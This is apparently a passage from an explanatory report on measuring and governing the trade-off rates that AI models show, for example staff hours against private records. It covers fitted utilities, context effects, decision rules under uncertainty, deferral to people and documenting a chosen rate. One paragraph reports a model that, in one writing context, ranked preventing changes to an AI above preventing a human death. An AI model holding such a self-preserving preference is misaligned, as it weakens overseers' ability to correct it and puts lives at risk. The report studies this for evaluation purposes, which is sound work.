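| Records kept private | Hours of equal utility | Hours per record, on average | Hours for a small further change, per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 38 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 241 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

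The last column is the ratio of the two slopes at the matched quantities. An auditor could report any rate from 1.9 to 6 from the same pair of curves, and some of those rates are below the 3 hours that the rater refused. When the quantities are lives, the curves for two countries can cross, so the model scores one country's lives higher when the numbers are small and the other's higher when they are large.

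The curve also has no value at zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. An auditor who cares about small changes from doing nothing therefore has to test them directly.

Adding a constant to every utility does not affect the rate found by matching quantities, which is one advantage over another measure, the ratio of two utility levels. If keeping one record private has a utility of 1.2, saving one hour has 0.2 and no change has 0, the ratio is 6. If an error in the fit puts "no change" 0.1 too low relative to the other two outcomes, the ratio becomes 1.3/0.3, or about 4.3. If the error puts it 0.1 too high, the ratio becomes 1.1/0.1, or 11. Even with the right zero, the ratio is a trade-off rate only if utility is proportional to quantity.

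### Saying what happens otherwise

A model asked to compare "one record stays private" with "staff save 6 hours" could treat them as two actions or as two pieces of news. Records normally stay private, so the first adds little information, while the second is an unexpected benefit. A model that compares them as news could pick the 6 hours even if it would not expose a record to save that time.

The same ambiguity affects questions about lives. In a public re-run of the released code with GPT-4o, the original wording gave a rate of 6.2 American lives for one Japanese life. The rate fell to 1.7 when the question stated who would be saved and who would die under each option. The rate between Christian and atheist lives fell from 5.9 to 1.4.

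The original paper's first author replied that the questions deliberately describe observations relative to a normal state of the world, so spelling out the alternative changes what the model is evaluating. The author also acknowledged that the models have no single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering brings the rates much closer to 1.

If this reply is right, the original rates may accurately answer the original question, but they poorly predict whom a model would save if it had to choose. An office auditor usually wants to know how the assistant chooses between actions, so the question should compare "staff save 6 hours and one record is exposed" with "staff save no time and no record is exposed". The auditor should also let the assistant reason if it will do so in use.

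### Adding a neutral option

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the unequal values came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare every pair of the 11 countries in the original analysis, in both directions and three times each. They used a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle and a four-point scale without it. The model chose "No preference" in 100% of the comparisons that offered it. On the four-point scale, it favoured some countries over others, as in the original study.

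This shows that a forced choice can produce a ranking from a model that states no preference when allowed to. It doesn't show that the model values all lives equally. Developers may have trained it to state no preference when asked about nationality, and it might still treat lives unequally when the comparison is less obvious. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of fitting curves, so their results don't include an exchange rate to compare with 10 to 1.

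An auditor could learn more by offering the neutral option when the numbers of lives are unequal. If the model values one person in Japan and one in the United States equally, it should prefer saving ten people in the United States to saving one in Japan. If it still answers "No preference", it may be declining to compare the lives, so the answer isn't evidence that it values them equally.

A model's answers can also show indifference when there is no neutral option. When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It consistently chose the money when the amount was raised to $10,000 and the car when it was lowered to $1,000. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o expresses indifference by always answering "A", and they found that treating such answers as 50–50 made the fitted utilities much better at predicting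 other choices.

These three amounts fit a preferential gap as well as they fit indifference. The auditor can tell the two apart by running the small-improvement test on the model with offers of $2,500 and $3,500. The same test works for the 6-hour offer.

### Changing the task

People mostly ask assistants to write emails, reports and code, and trade-offs come up during these tasks. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether the task changes a model's choices. They asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before answering. The 50 outcomes covered money, animals, human lives, world events, AI systems' resources and the model's own future, and each model made 122,500 choices.

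The overall order of the outcomes hardly changed between contexts. The rankings from two contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

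Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, which they define as ratios of utility levels with "no change" at zero. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest, on average over the models. This figure ranged from 1.69 for the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of the variation across contexts may come from the measure, because ratios are very sensitive when a utility is close to zero. This probably helps explain why the largest ratio was 38 times the smallest at the 95th percentile. Sampling error alone would also make the largest of five estimates exceed the smallest. Between two contexts, the ratio typically changed by a factor of 1.55.

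A separate experiment on preferences between countries provides a better control for noise. With Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context altered the choices significantly in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for paraphrasing the question and 5% for changing the temperature. Asking with no task was no more neutral than the other contexts. All five models ranked richer countries higher with no task than they did on average, and the no-task context was the second most unusual of the five in the experiment on utilities.

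In the office, a 2.47-fold shift could raise the rate from 4 hours per record to 9.9. Both rates agree with the rater's answers, but the assistant would accept the 6-hour offer in one context and refuse it in the other. An auditor should therefore measure the rate on the tasks the assistant will do, such as replying to a client and closing an internal ticket.

Comparing a model's answers with its actions also helps. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, and checked whether each model named the option with its highest fitted utility. The largest models did so just over 60% of the time. This suggests a real but loose connection between forced choices and other answers, but these questions were hypothetical and did not test actions. To test the office assistant's actions, the auditor can build an environment with fake records,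 include a shortcut that exposes one of them, and vary how much time the shortcut saves.

### When one model has several orderings

So far, we have assumed that the assistant has one rate in each context. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that a model's choices may instead come from several rankings, each internally consistent. They repeatedly asked seven open models to compare jokes, the people in self-driving-car dilemmas, the populations of American cities, and the half-lives of isotopes.

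The researchers first tested whether one ranking plus noise could explain the choices. If each option has one score and the noise is equal, a model that picks X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 80% of the time should pick X over Z at least 80% of the time. In nearly all cases, the models broke this rule too often for a single noisy ranking to explain their choices, even with the question's wording and order held fixed.

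The rule can fail for a single ranking if some options have noisier scores than others, which the fit in *Utility Engineering* allows. A cycle of preferences is harder to explain. In the car dilemmas, the open model GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model that picks one of up to five rankings at random and makes a Bradley-Terry choice using that ranking, with some chance of a coin flip instead. In most cases, this model predicted new comparisons at least as well as a single ranking did. For the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

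A model with several inferred rankings doesn't necessarily have several sets of values. Describing models' comparisons of city populations took up to 4.86 rankings, although each question has a correct answer. Denver was third in some of DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings and 41st in its main one. The inferred rankings also haven't been independently confirmed, and the method became less reliable with five rankings in tests on artificial data.

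Still, an auditor should check for this pattern, because it changes what a measured rate means. Compare an assistant that has one rate of 6.5 and makes frequent mistakes with one that uses a rate of 4 half the time and 9 the other half, and makes few mistakes:

| Offer for one record | Accepts, one rate (k = 6.5, a = 0.5) | Accepts, two rates (k = 4 or 9, a = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 15% | 1% |
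| 5 hours | 32% | 49% |
| 6.5 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 68% | 51% |
| 10 hours | 85% | 99% |

Both assistants accept half of the 6.5-hour offers, so an auditor who looks only for the 50% point would report the same rate for each. Asking about offers on either side of 6.5 hours reveals the plateau from 5 to 8 hours. A preferential gap could also produce this plateau. To distinguish the two explanations, the auditor can ask about 5 and 8 hours in the same conversation. If the assistant keeps one rate throughout a conversation, it will accept both offers or refuse both. If it chooses at random within a gap, it will sometimes accept one and refuse the other. This test is imperfect because a language model may also repeat its first answer for consistency.

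### Comparing a model's rate with people's

A measured rate is easier to judge when people have faced the same trade-off, as they have with waiting for money. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different amount after 1 to 60 months, and estimated the later amount at which each model would choose either option equally often. This is the same matching procedure, applied to dollars and delay.

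They then compared GPT-4o's answers with two discount curves. Under exponential discounting, each month of delay reduces a payment's value by the same percentage. Under hyperbolic discounting, that percentage shrinks as the delay grows. The answers fitted the hyperbolic curve closely and the exponential one poorly. The researchers note that people also tend to discount hyperbolically.

The choice of curve matters when someone extends a rate beyond the delays in the data. Suppose a model rates $1,500 in a year as equal to $1,000 now. The equivalent amount in five years would be $3,500 on a simple hyperbolic curve and about $7,600 on an exponential one. Two hyperbolic discounters can also have different rates. One might want $1,120 in a year instead of $1,000 now, and another might want $2,200. An auditor would have to compare the amounts as well as the curves to say that a model values time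 as people do.

People's answers may also come from several rankings. Chawla and colleagues applied their method to human judgments of the car dilemmas. The main ranking, with a weight of 59%, tended to favor children and pregnant women. Another, with a weight of 26%, tended to favor doctors and executives over them. Gemma 4 31B's ranking resembled the main one, with a correlation of 0.68. Comparing the model only with the human average would not have shown which people it agreed with.

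The company's own raters are the closest human benchmark for hours and records. The auditor should give the raters and the assistant the same offers in the same words, because a difference in wording could otherwise look like a difference in values.

### What to report with a rate

A measured rate should come with enough detail for someone else to repeat the measurement and see which decisions it affects. Here is an invented report for the office assistant:

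| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| System | The assistant, with its version, date and usual instructions; the reward model has a separate report |
| Trade | One record exposed instead of none, for extra hours, starting from no hours saved |
| Question | Full wording, with both consequences of each option |
| Context | Internal tickets and client emails |
| Answer format | "A" or "B" in both orders, 50 times each, after reasoning; repeated with "cannot decide" |
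| Acceptance rates in tickets | 5% at 4 hours, 45% at 6, 70% at 7 and 95% at 9 |
| Use of "cannot decide" in tickets | 20% of answers at 6 hours, none at 4 or 9 |
| Calculation | Straight line between the offers on either side of 50%; no data excluded |
| Rate in tickets | 6.2 hours per record |
| Rate in client emails | 8.9 hours per record |
| Raters' answers to the same offers | Refuse 3 hours, accept 10 |

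Both rates lie within the raters' range of 3 to 10. An auditor who reported only the 6.2 would hide that the assistant usually accepts 7 hours for one record when closing a ticket but usually refuses the same offer when writing to a client.

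## Decide what to do while the rate is open

The assistant may get an offer of 6 hours for one record while the trade-off rate could still be anywhere from 3 to 10. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that a decision maker in this position can keep the whole range and apply a rule for deciding under uncertainty, instead of picking one of the theories that fit the data and treating it as true. Different rules give different answers for this offer.

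### Several rules for one offer

The strictest rule is to act only when every admissible rate leads to the same choice. As before, this rule gives no answer in the 6-hour case, because accepting gains 3 hours if k is 3 but loses the equivalent of 4 hours if k is 10.

Under a second rule, called maximin, the assistant picks the option with the best worst case. Accepting could leave the company 4 hours worse off and refusing leaves it where it was, so the assistant refuses. The robot that drove around the lava in Inverse Reward Design used a similarly cautious rule.

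Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer minimax regret because maximin tends to produce overly conservative behaviour. Regret is again how far a choice falls short of the best one available. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret over all possible rewards is smallest. The largest regret from refusing is 3 hours, when k is 3, and the largest from accepting is 4 hours, when k is 10, so the assistant refuses. Whatever the true rate, accepting would have been better by at most 3 hours.

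But we could also measure everything in records. Accepting is then worth 6/k − 1 records, which is +1 if k is 3 and −0.4 if k is 10. The largest regret is 1 for refusing and 0.4 for accepting, so now the assistant accepts.

The last rule is to average over k, which needs a prior. The table uses one that is flat on k:

| Rule | Accepting | Refusing | Decision | Accepts offers above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
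| Best worst case, in hours | −4 | 0 | Refuse | 10 hours |
| Smallest maximum regret, in hours | 4 | 3 | Refuse | 6.5 hours |
| Smallest maximum regret, in records | 0.4 | 1 | Accept | 4.62 hours |
| Best average, in hours | −0.5 | 0 | Refuse | 6.5 hours |
| Best average, in records | +0.03 | 0 | Accept | 5.81 hours |

The last column shows that each rule implies its own rate. An assistant that follows maximin behaves like one with k = 10, so a developer who adopts the rule to avoid choosing a rate has still chosen the top of the range. And if k is really 3, refusing a thousand separate 6-hour offers loses 3,000 hours.

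The choice of unit, like averaging across raters, depends on an assumption that the raters' choices can't test. A company that knows how much it values an hour of staff time, and is unsure only about privacy, has a good reason to use hours.

### What else can change the answer

Maximin also depends on the starting point. Suppose the plan that saves 6 hours and exposes one record is already running, and the assistant can cancel it. Compared with letting it run, cancelling gains k − 6 hours, which is −3 in the worst case, so the assistant lets the plan run. Under the same rule, the assistant would not have started the plan. Regret avoids this problem because it compares the options with each other at each rate.

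Regret has a different weakness. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) shows that removing one option can change which of the others the rule picks, and that the rule's choice may not be the best one under any set of probabilities. The paper's results are easy to reproduce in the office by adding a plan that saves 13 hours and exposes two records:

| Option | Value if k = 3 | Value if k = 10 | Largest regret |
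|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 6 hours for one record | +3 | −4 | 4 |
| 13 hours for two records | +7 | −7 | 7 |

The assistant now picks the 6-hour plan, which it refused when the only alternative was to do nothing. No trade-off rate makes this plan the best option. The 13-hour plan is better if the rate is below 6.5, and doing nothing is better if it is above 6.5. Over two such tasks, the assistant saves 12 hours and exposes two records, when it could have saved 13 hours with the same exposure. It can avoid this by applying the rule to both tasks together.

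Allowing the assistant to choose at random lowers the largest regret. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that, with two options and real doubt about which is better, minimax regret always mixes them. If M₁ and M₂ are the largest regrets of the two options, the mixture brings the figure down to

M₁M₂/(M₁ + M₂)

In hours, this means accepting 43% of 6-hour offers, and the largest average regret is 12/7, or about 1.7 hours. But an assistant that makes a separate random draw for each offer would accept 29% of 5-hour offers and 57% of 7-hour offers. Given one of each, it would accept the 5-hour offer and refuse the 7-hour one about 12% of the time, wasting 2 hours each time compared with the reverse choice.

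### Asking a person

The assistant could instead ask someone whenever the admissible rates lead to different choices. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more selective rule: a system hands over a decision when its own expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. The survey distinguishes this from clarification, in which the system asks a question but still makes the decision itself. In the office example, the assistant might clarify by asking only whether the record is a lunch order or a medical file.

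Suppose every rate from 3 to 10 is equally likely, the person knows the right rate, and asking takes 15 minutes of staff time. For a 6-hour offer, the assistant's best choice without asking is to refuse, which loses 39 minutes on average, so it should ask. For a 9.5-hour offer, accepting loses only about a minute on average, so it should accept without asking. By the same calculation, the assistant should ask only about offers between about 4.9 and 8.1 hours, even though the right choice depends on the rate for every offer between 3 and 10 hours.

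*Admissibility Alignment* (2026) sets up a similar choice between acting, escalating to a person and aborting, with a fixed penalty for each of the last two. A fixed penalty for aborting doesn't suit the office, because the loss from refusing an offer depends on its size. If k is 3, refusing a 4-hour offer loses 1 hour and refusing a 9-hour offer loses 6.

Asking a person works best when undecided cases are rare and someone can answer them. If the assistant gets 200 undecided offers a day and each takes 15 minutes to review, that is 50 hours of reviewing a day, and the reviewers will probably start approving offers without reading them. Undecided cases also become more common as the number of goods grows. If two plans differ at random on each good and nobody knows any of the rates, one plan is better on every good half the time with two goods, but only about 6% of the time with five and 0.2%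 with ten, so almost every choice would go to a person.

Reusing a person's answers helps if the range is wide only because nobody has asked. Once the person refuses to give up a record for 6 hours, the assistant can refuse every smaller offer of the same kind. If the person has a preferential gap from 5 to 8 hours, asking again won't produce a better answer, and a standing policy makes more sense than collecting arbitrary answers every day.

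### The argument that safe assistants need uncertainty

The assistant also needs a reason to ask. In the game that Benavoli and colleagues study, an assistant learns a person's utility from their stated preferences. It then acts, does nothing or defers, and if it defers, the person can let the action go ahead or stop it. When messages are free, the value of deferring depends on two things:

| | Assistant is certain of the person's utility | Assistant is uncertain |
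|---|---|---|
| Person makes no errors | As good as the best alternative | Always optimal |
| Person sometimes errs | Never optimal | Sometimes optimal |

Suppose the person decides correctly 80% of the time. If the assistant is certain that k is 7, refusing a 6-hour offer is right, and deferring to the person adds a 20% chance of a mistake that loses one hour. If the assistant thinks k is equally likely to be 4 or 8, accepting and refusing both have an expected value of zero. Deferring then gains an average of 1.6 hours if k is 4 and loses an average of 0.4 hours if k is 8. The overall expected gain is 0.6 hours, so deferring is worthwhile if it takes 15 minutes of the person's time, but not if it takes a full hour.

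When asking carries a penalty, an assistant that is certain about a person's utility never defers, even if that person makes no errors. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that assistants shouldn't rely on a model that returns only a single best estimate of utility, as an ordinary reward model does. In their 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences, the assistant with a single estimate never deferred, while those that tracked their uncertainty, even approximately, sometimes did.

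Their objection to forced choices, described earlier, builds on this, because a careful person who looks error-prone moves to the bottom row of the table. If the person can answer "incomparable" and the assistant learns several utilities, deferring to an error-free person is again never worse than the alternatives. Benavoli and colleagues expect such an assistant to defer more often, because several utilities are harder to estimate than one. The extra deferrals would add to the reviewers' workload.

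The argument assumes utilitarianism, expected utility maximisation and Bayesian reasoning. It also assumes that the assistant's only aim is to satisfy the person's preferences, so it gives no assurance about an assistant with other goals, even if it is very uncertain. Uncertainty is necessary only if the assistant decides for itself when to defer. A company could instead block every exposure that a person hasn't approved.

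The paper's third requirement is that no amount of task success makes up for ignoring a shutdown command, which means the trade-off rate is infinite in this one case. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that strict priorities are harder to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive. Similarly, an infinite rate for private records could stop the assistant from opening any file.

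### Keeping the present state

A simple default is to leave things as they are unless a change is better at every admissible rate. This blocks the money pump described earlier, because the assistant never swaps a plan for one that is worse at some admissible rate. The default suits decisions where acting can't be undone and waiting does little harm. Nobody can undo an exposure, but the assistant may be able to take the 6-hour offer tomorrow, after someone has settled the rate. The default loses this advantage if the offer expires tonight.

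Manski criticises a similar default in medicine, where doctors often keep an existing treatment unless a trial's statistical test favours the new one. The usual tests allow a 5% chance of adopting a treatment that is no better, but a 10–20% chance of missing one that is better. Manski and Tetenov object that nothing in the theory justifies this asymmetry, and that the tests don't account for how much patients lose from each kind of error. The office default has the same weakness, since an assistant that follows it refuses 9.9 hours in exchange for one record, although accepting would lose at most 0.1 hours and could gain 6.9.

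Developers can also keep the system close to its present state during training. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024) defines risk as the chance that training leaves a system no better than before, judged by the true reward. Its method moves the system less in directions where the reward estimates are uncertain. In a toy problem with three options, this cut the chance of doing worse from 39% to 0.15%. The theory assumes that the estimates vary around a true reward with bell-shaped noise, and that training changes the system only slightly. Like an ensemble, the method can't correct an error that every reward model shares.

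### Letting an accountable body choose

Someone with the authority can also set the rate directly. Manski cites the economist Paul Samuelson, who held that society, not economists, should decide what counts as social welfare. In the office, a privacy committee might choose 8 hours per record. The assistant would then treat similar offers consistently, and anyone who objected would know whom to ask for a change.

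The committee needs to see the range of possible rates and what could be lost by setting the rate too high or too low. With a rate of 8, the assistant could refuse an offer of almost 8 hours when k is really 3, which loses nearly 5 hours, or accept an offer just above 8 when k is really 10, which loses nearly 2. The committee should also include people whose records are at risk, since the staff who save the hours may not be the ones harmed by an exposure. This approach fails if the committee approves whatever rate training produced without examining it, or if the company applies a rate meant for lunch orders to medical files.

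### Training on several rewards at once

A developer can also keep hours and privacy as separate rewards and train a set of policies, or ways of behaving, that balance them differently. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does better on one reward without doing worse on another. Most such methods need a separate numerical reward for each objective. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, learn the rewards from comparisons with four possible answers: prefer A, prefer B, indifferent and incomparable.

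Their model extends Bradley-Terry. Suppose option A's utility exceeds option B's by t for time and by p for privacy, where either number can be negative. The four answers then have these scores:

- prefer A: (t + p)/2
- prefer B: −(t + p)/2
- indifferent: α
- incomparable: γ × |t − p|/√2 + β

The probability of each answer is proportional to exp(score). The constants α and β set how readily the person gives the last two answers, and γ sets how much a conflict between the objectives raises the probability of "incomparable".

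This model can reproduce the rater's preferential gap, which the older models of ties could not. If each hour adds 20 points for time and each exposed record subtracts 130 for privacy, with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.1, the model predicts that the rater will refuse 3 hours for one record, accept 10, and call both 6 and 6.5 incomparable with doing nothing. Each of these answers has a probability above 99%. "Incomparable" is the most likely answer between about 4.9 and 8.6 hours. The model also gives a 97% chance that the rater prefers 6.5 hours to 6 when both plans expose one record.

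Drago and colleagues assume that the developer knows how many objectives there are, that each utility is a weighted sum of known features, and that people answer as the model describes. They also assume that "incomparable" reflects a conflict between objectives, and not missing information or an ambiguous question. How much unlimited data can reveal depends on the number of objectives:

- With two objectives, the data identify the sum of the utilities. They identify the difference only up to its scale, and can't show which objective is which.
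- With three or more, infinitely many mixtures of the objectives fit equally well.

For two objectives, every policy that is best for some positive weighting of the learned rewards is also Pareto optimal for the true rewards. For three objectives, this holds only approximately when the weights are far from equal, and for more than three the guarantees are weak. Training is also harder than for an ordinary reward model. Drago and colleagues prove that, with several objectives, no model meeting their basic requirements has a convex loss (one without false low points), so training can stop at a poor solution.

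The only test so far used a simulated person in a 5 × 5 grid world, with ten runs of 5,000 comparisons each. With two objectives, the method recovered both rewards well. With three, it wrongly attributed part of the penalty for going near obstacles to the other two rewards.

The office still has to choose a rate after using this method. The sum of the two utilities is 20 × hours − 130 × records, so a policy trained on the sum trades at 6.5 hours per record and refuses the 6-hour offer that the rater couldn't decide on. Training one policy for each weighting avoids committing to a single rate, but some of those policies would accept 1 hour for a record, which the rater clearly refuses. The developer has to discard the policies that contradict the rater's clear answers, and someone then has to choose one of the rest.

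### A record for each important rate

Whichever approach a developer takes, they can publish a short record of the result. Some of the entries could come straight from the design process. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a method that tracks the region of weights consistent with a person's answers and collects more comparisons until the region is as small as the developer wants. The developer could then record the range of rates in the final region and the comparisons that narrowed it.

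Here is an invented record for the office assistant:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Trade | One private record exposed, in exchange for staff hours saved; excludes medical and financial files |
| Range | 3 to 10 hours per record; raters could not decide between 5 and 8 |
| What narrowed it | Raters refused 3 hours and accepted 10; follow-up questions located the edges of the gap |
| Rate in use | 8 hours per record |
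| What picked it | The privacy committee chose the top of the gap because exposures are permanent; the default training settings gave 6.2 |
| Who approved it | Chair of the privacy committee, with the date of approval and of the next review |

If nobody chose the rate, the fifth entry should name the training settings that produced it, and the last entry should read "nobody". Developers may be reluctant to publish that, or any explicit rate for trading away privacy. Publishing the exact rate also makes it easier to game, since an employee who knows the assistant accepts any shortcut that saves more than 8 hours can claim that one saves 9. A company worried about this could publish the range and the approver, and give the exact rate only to auditors.
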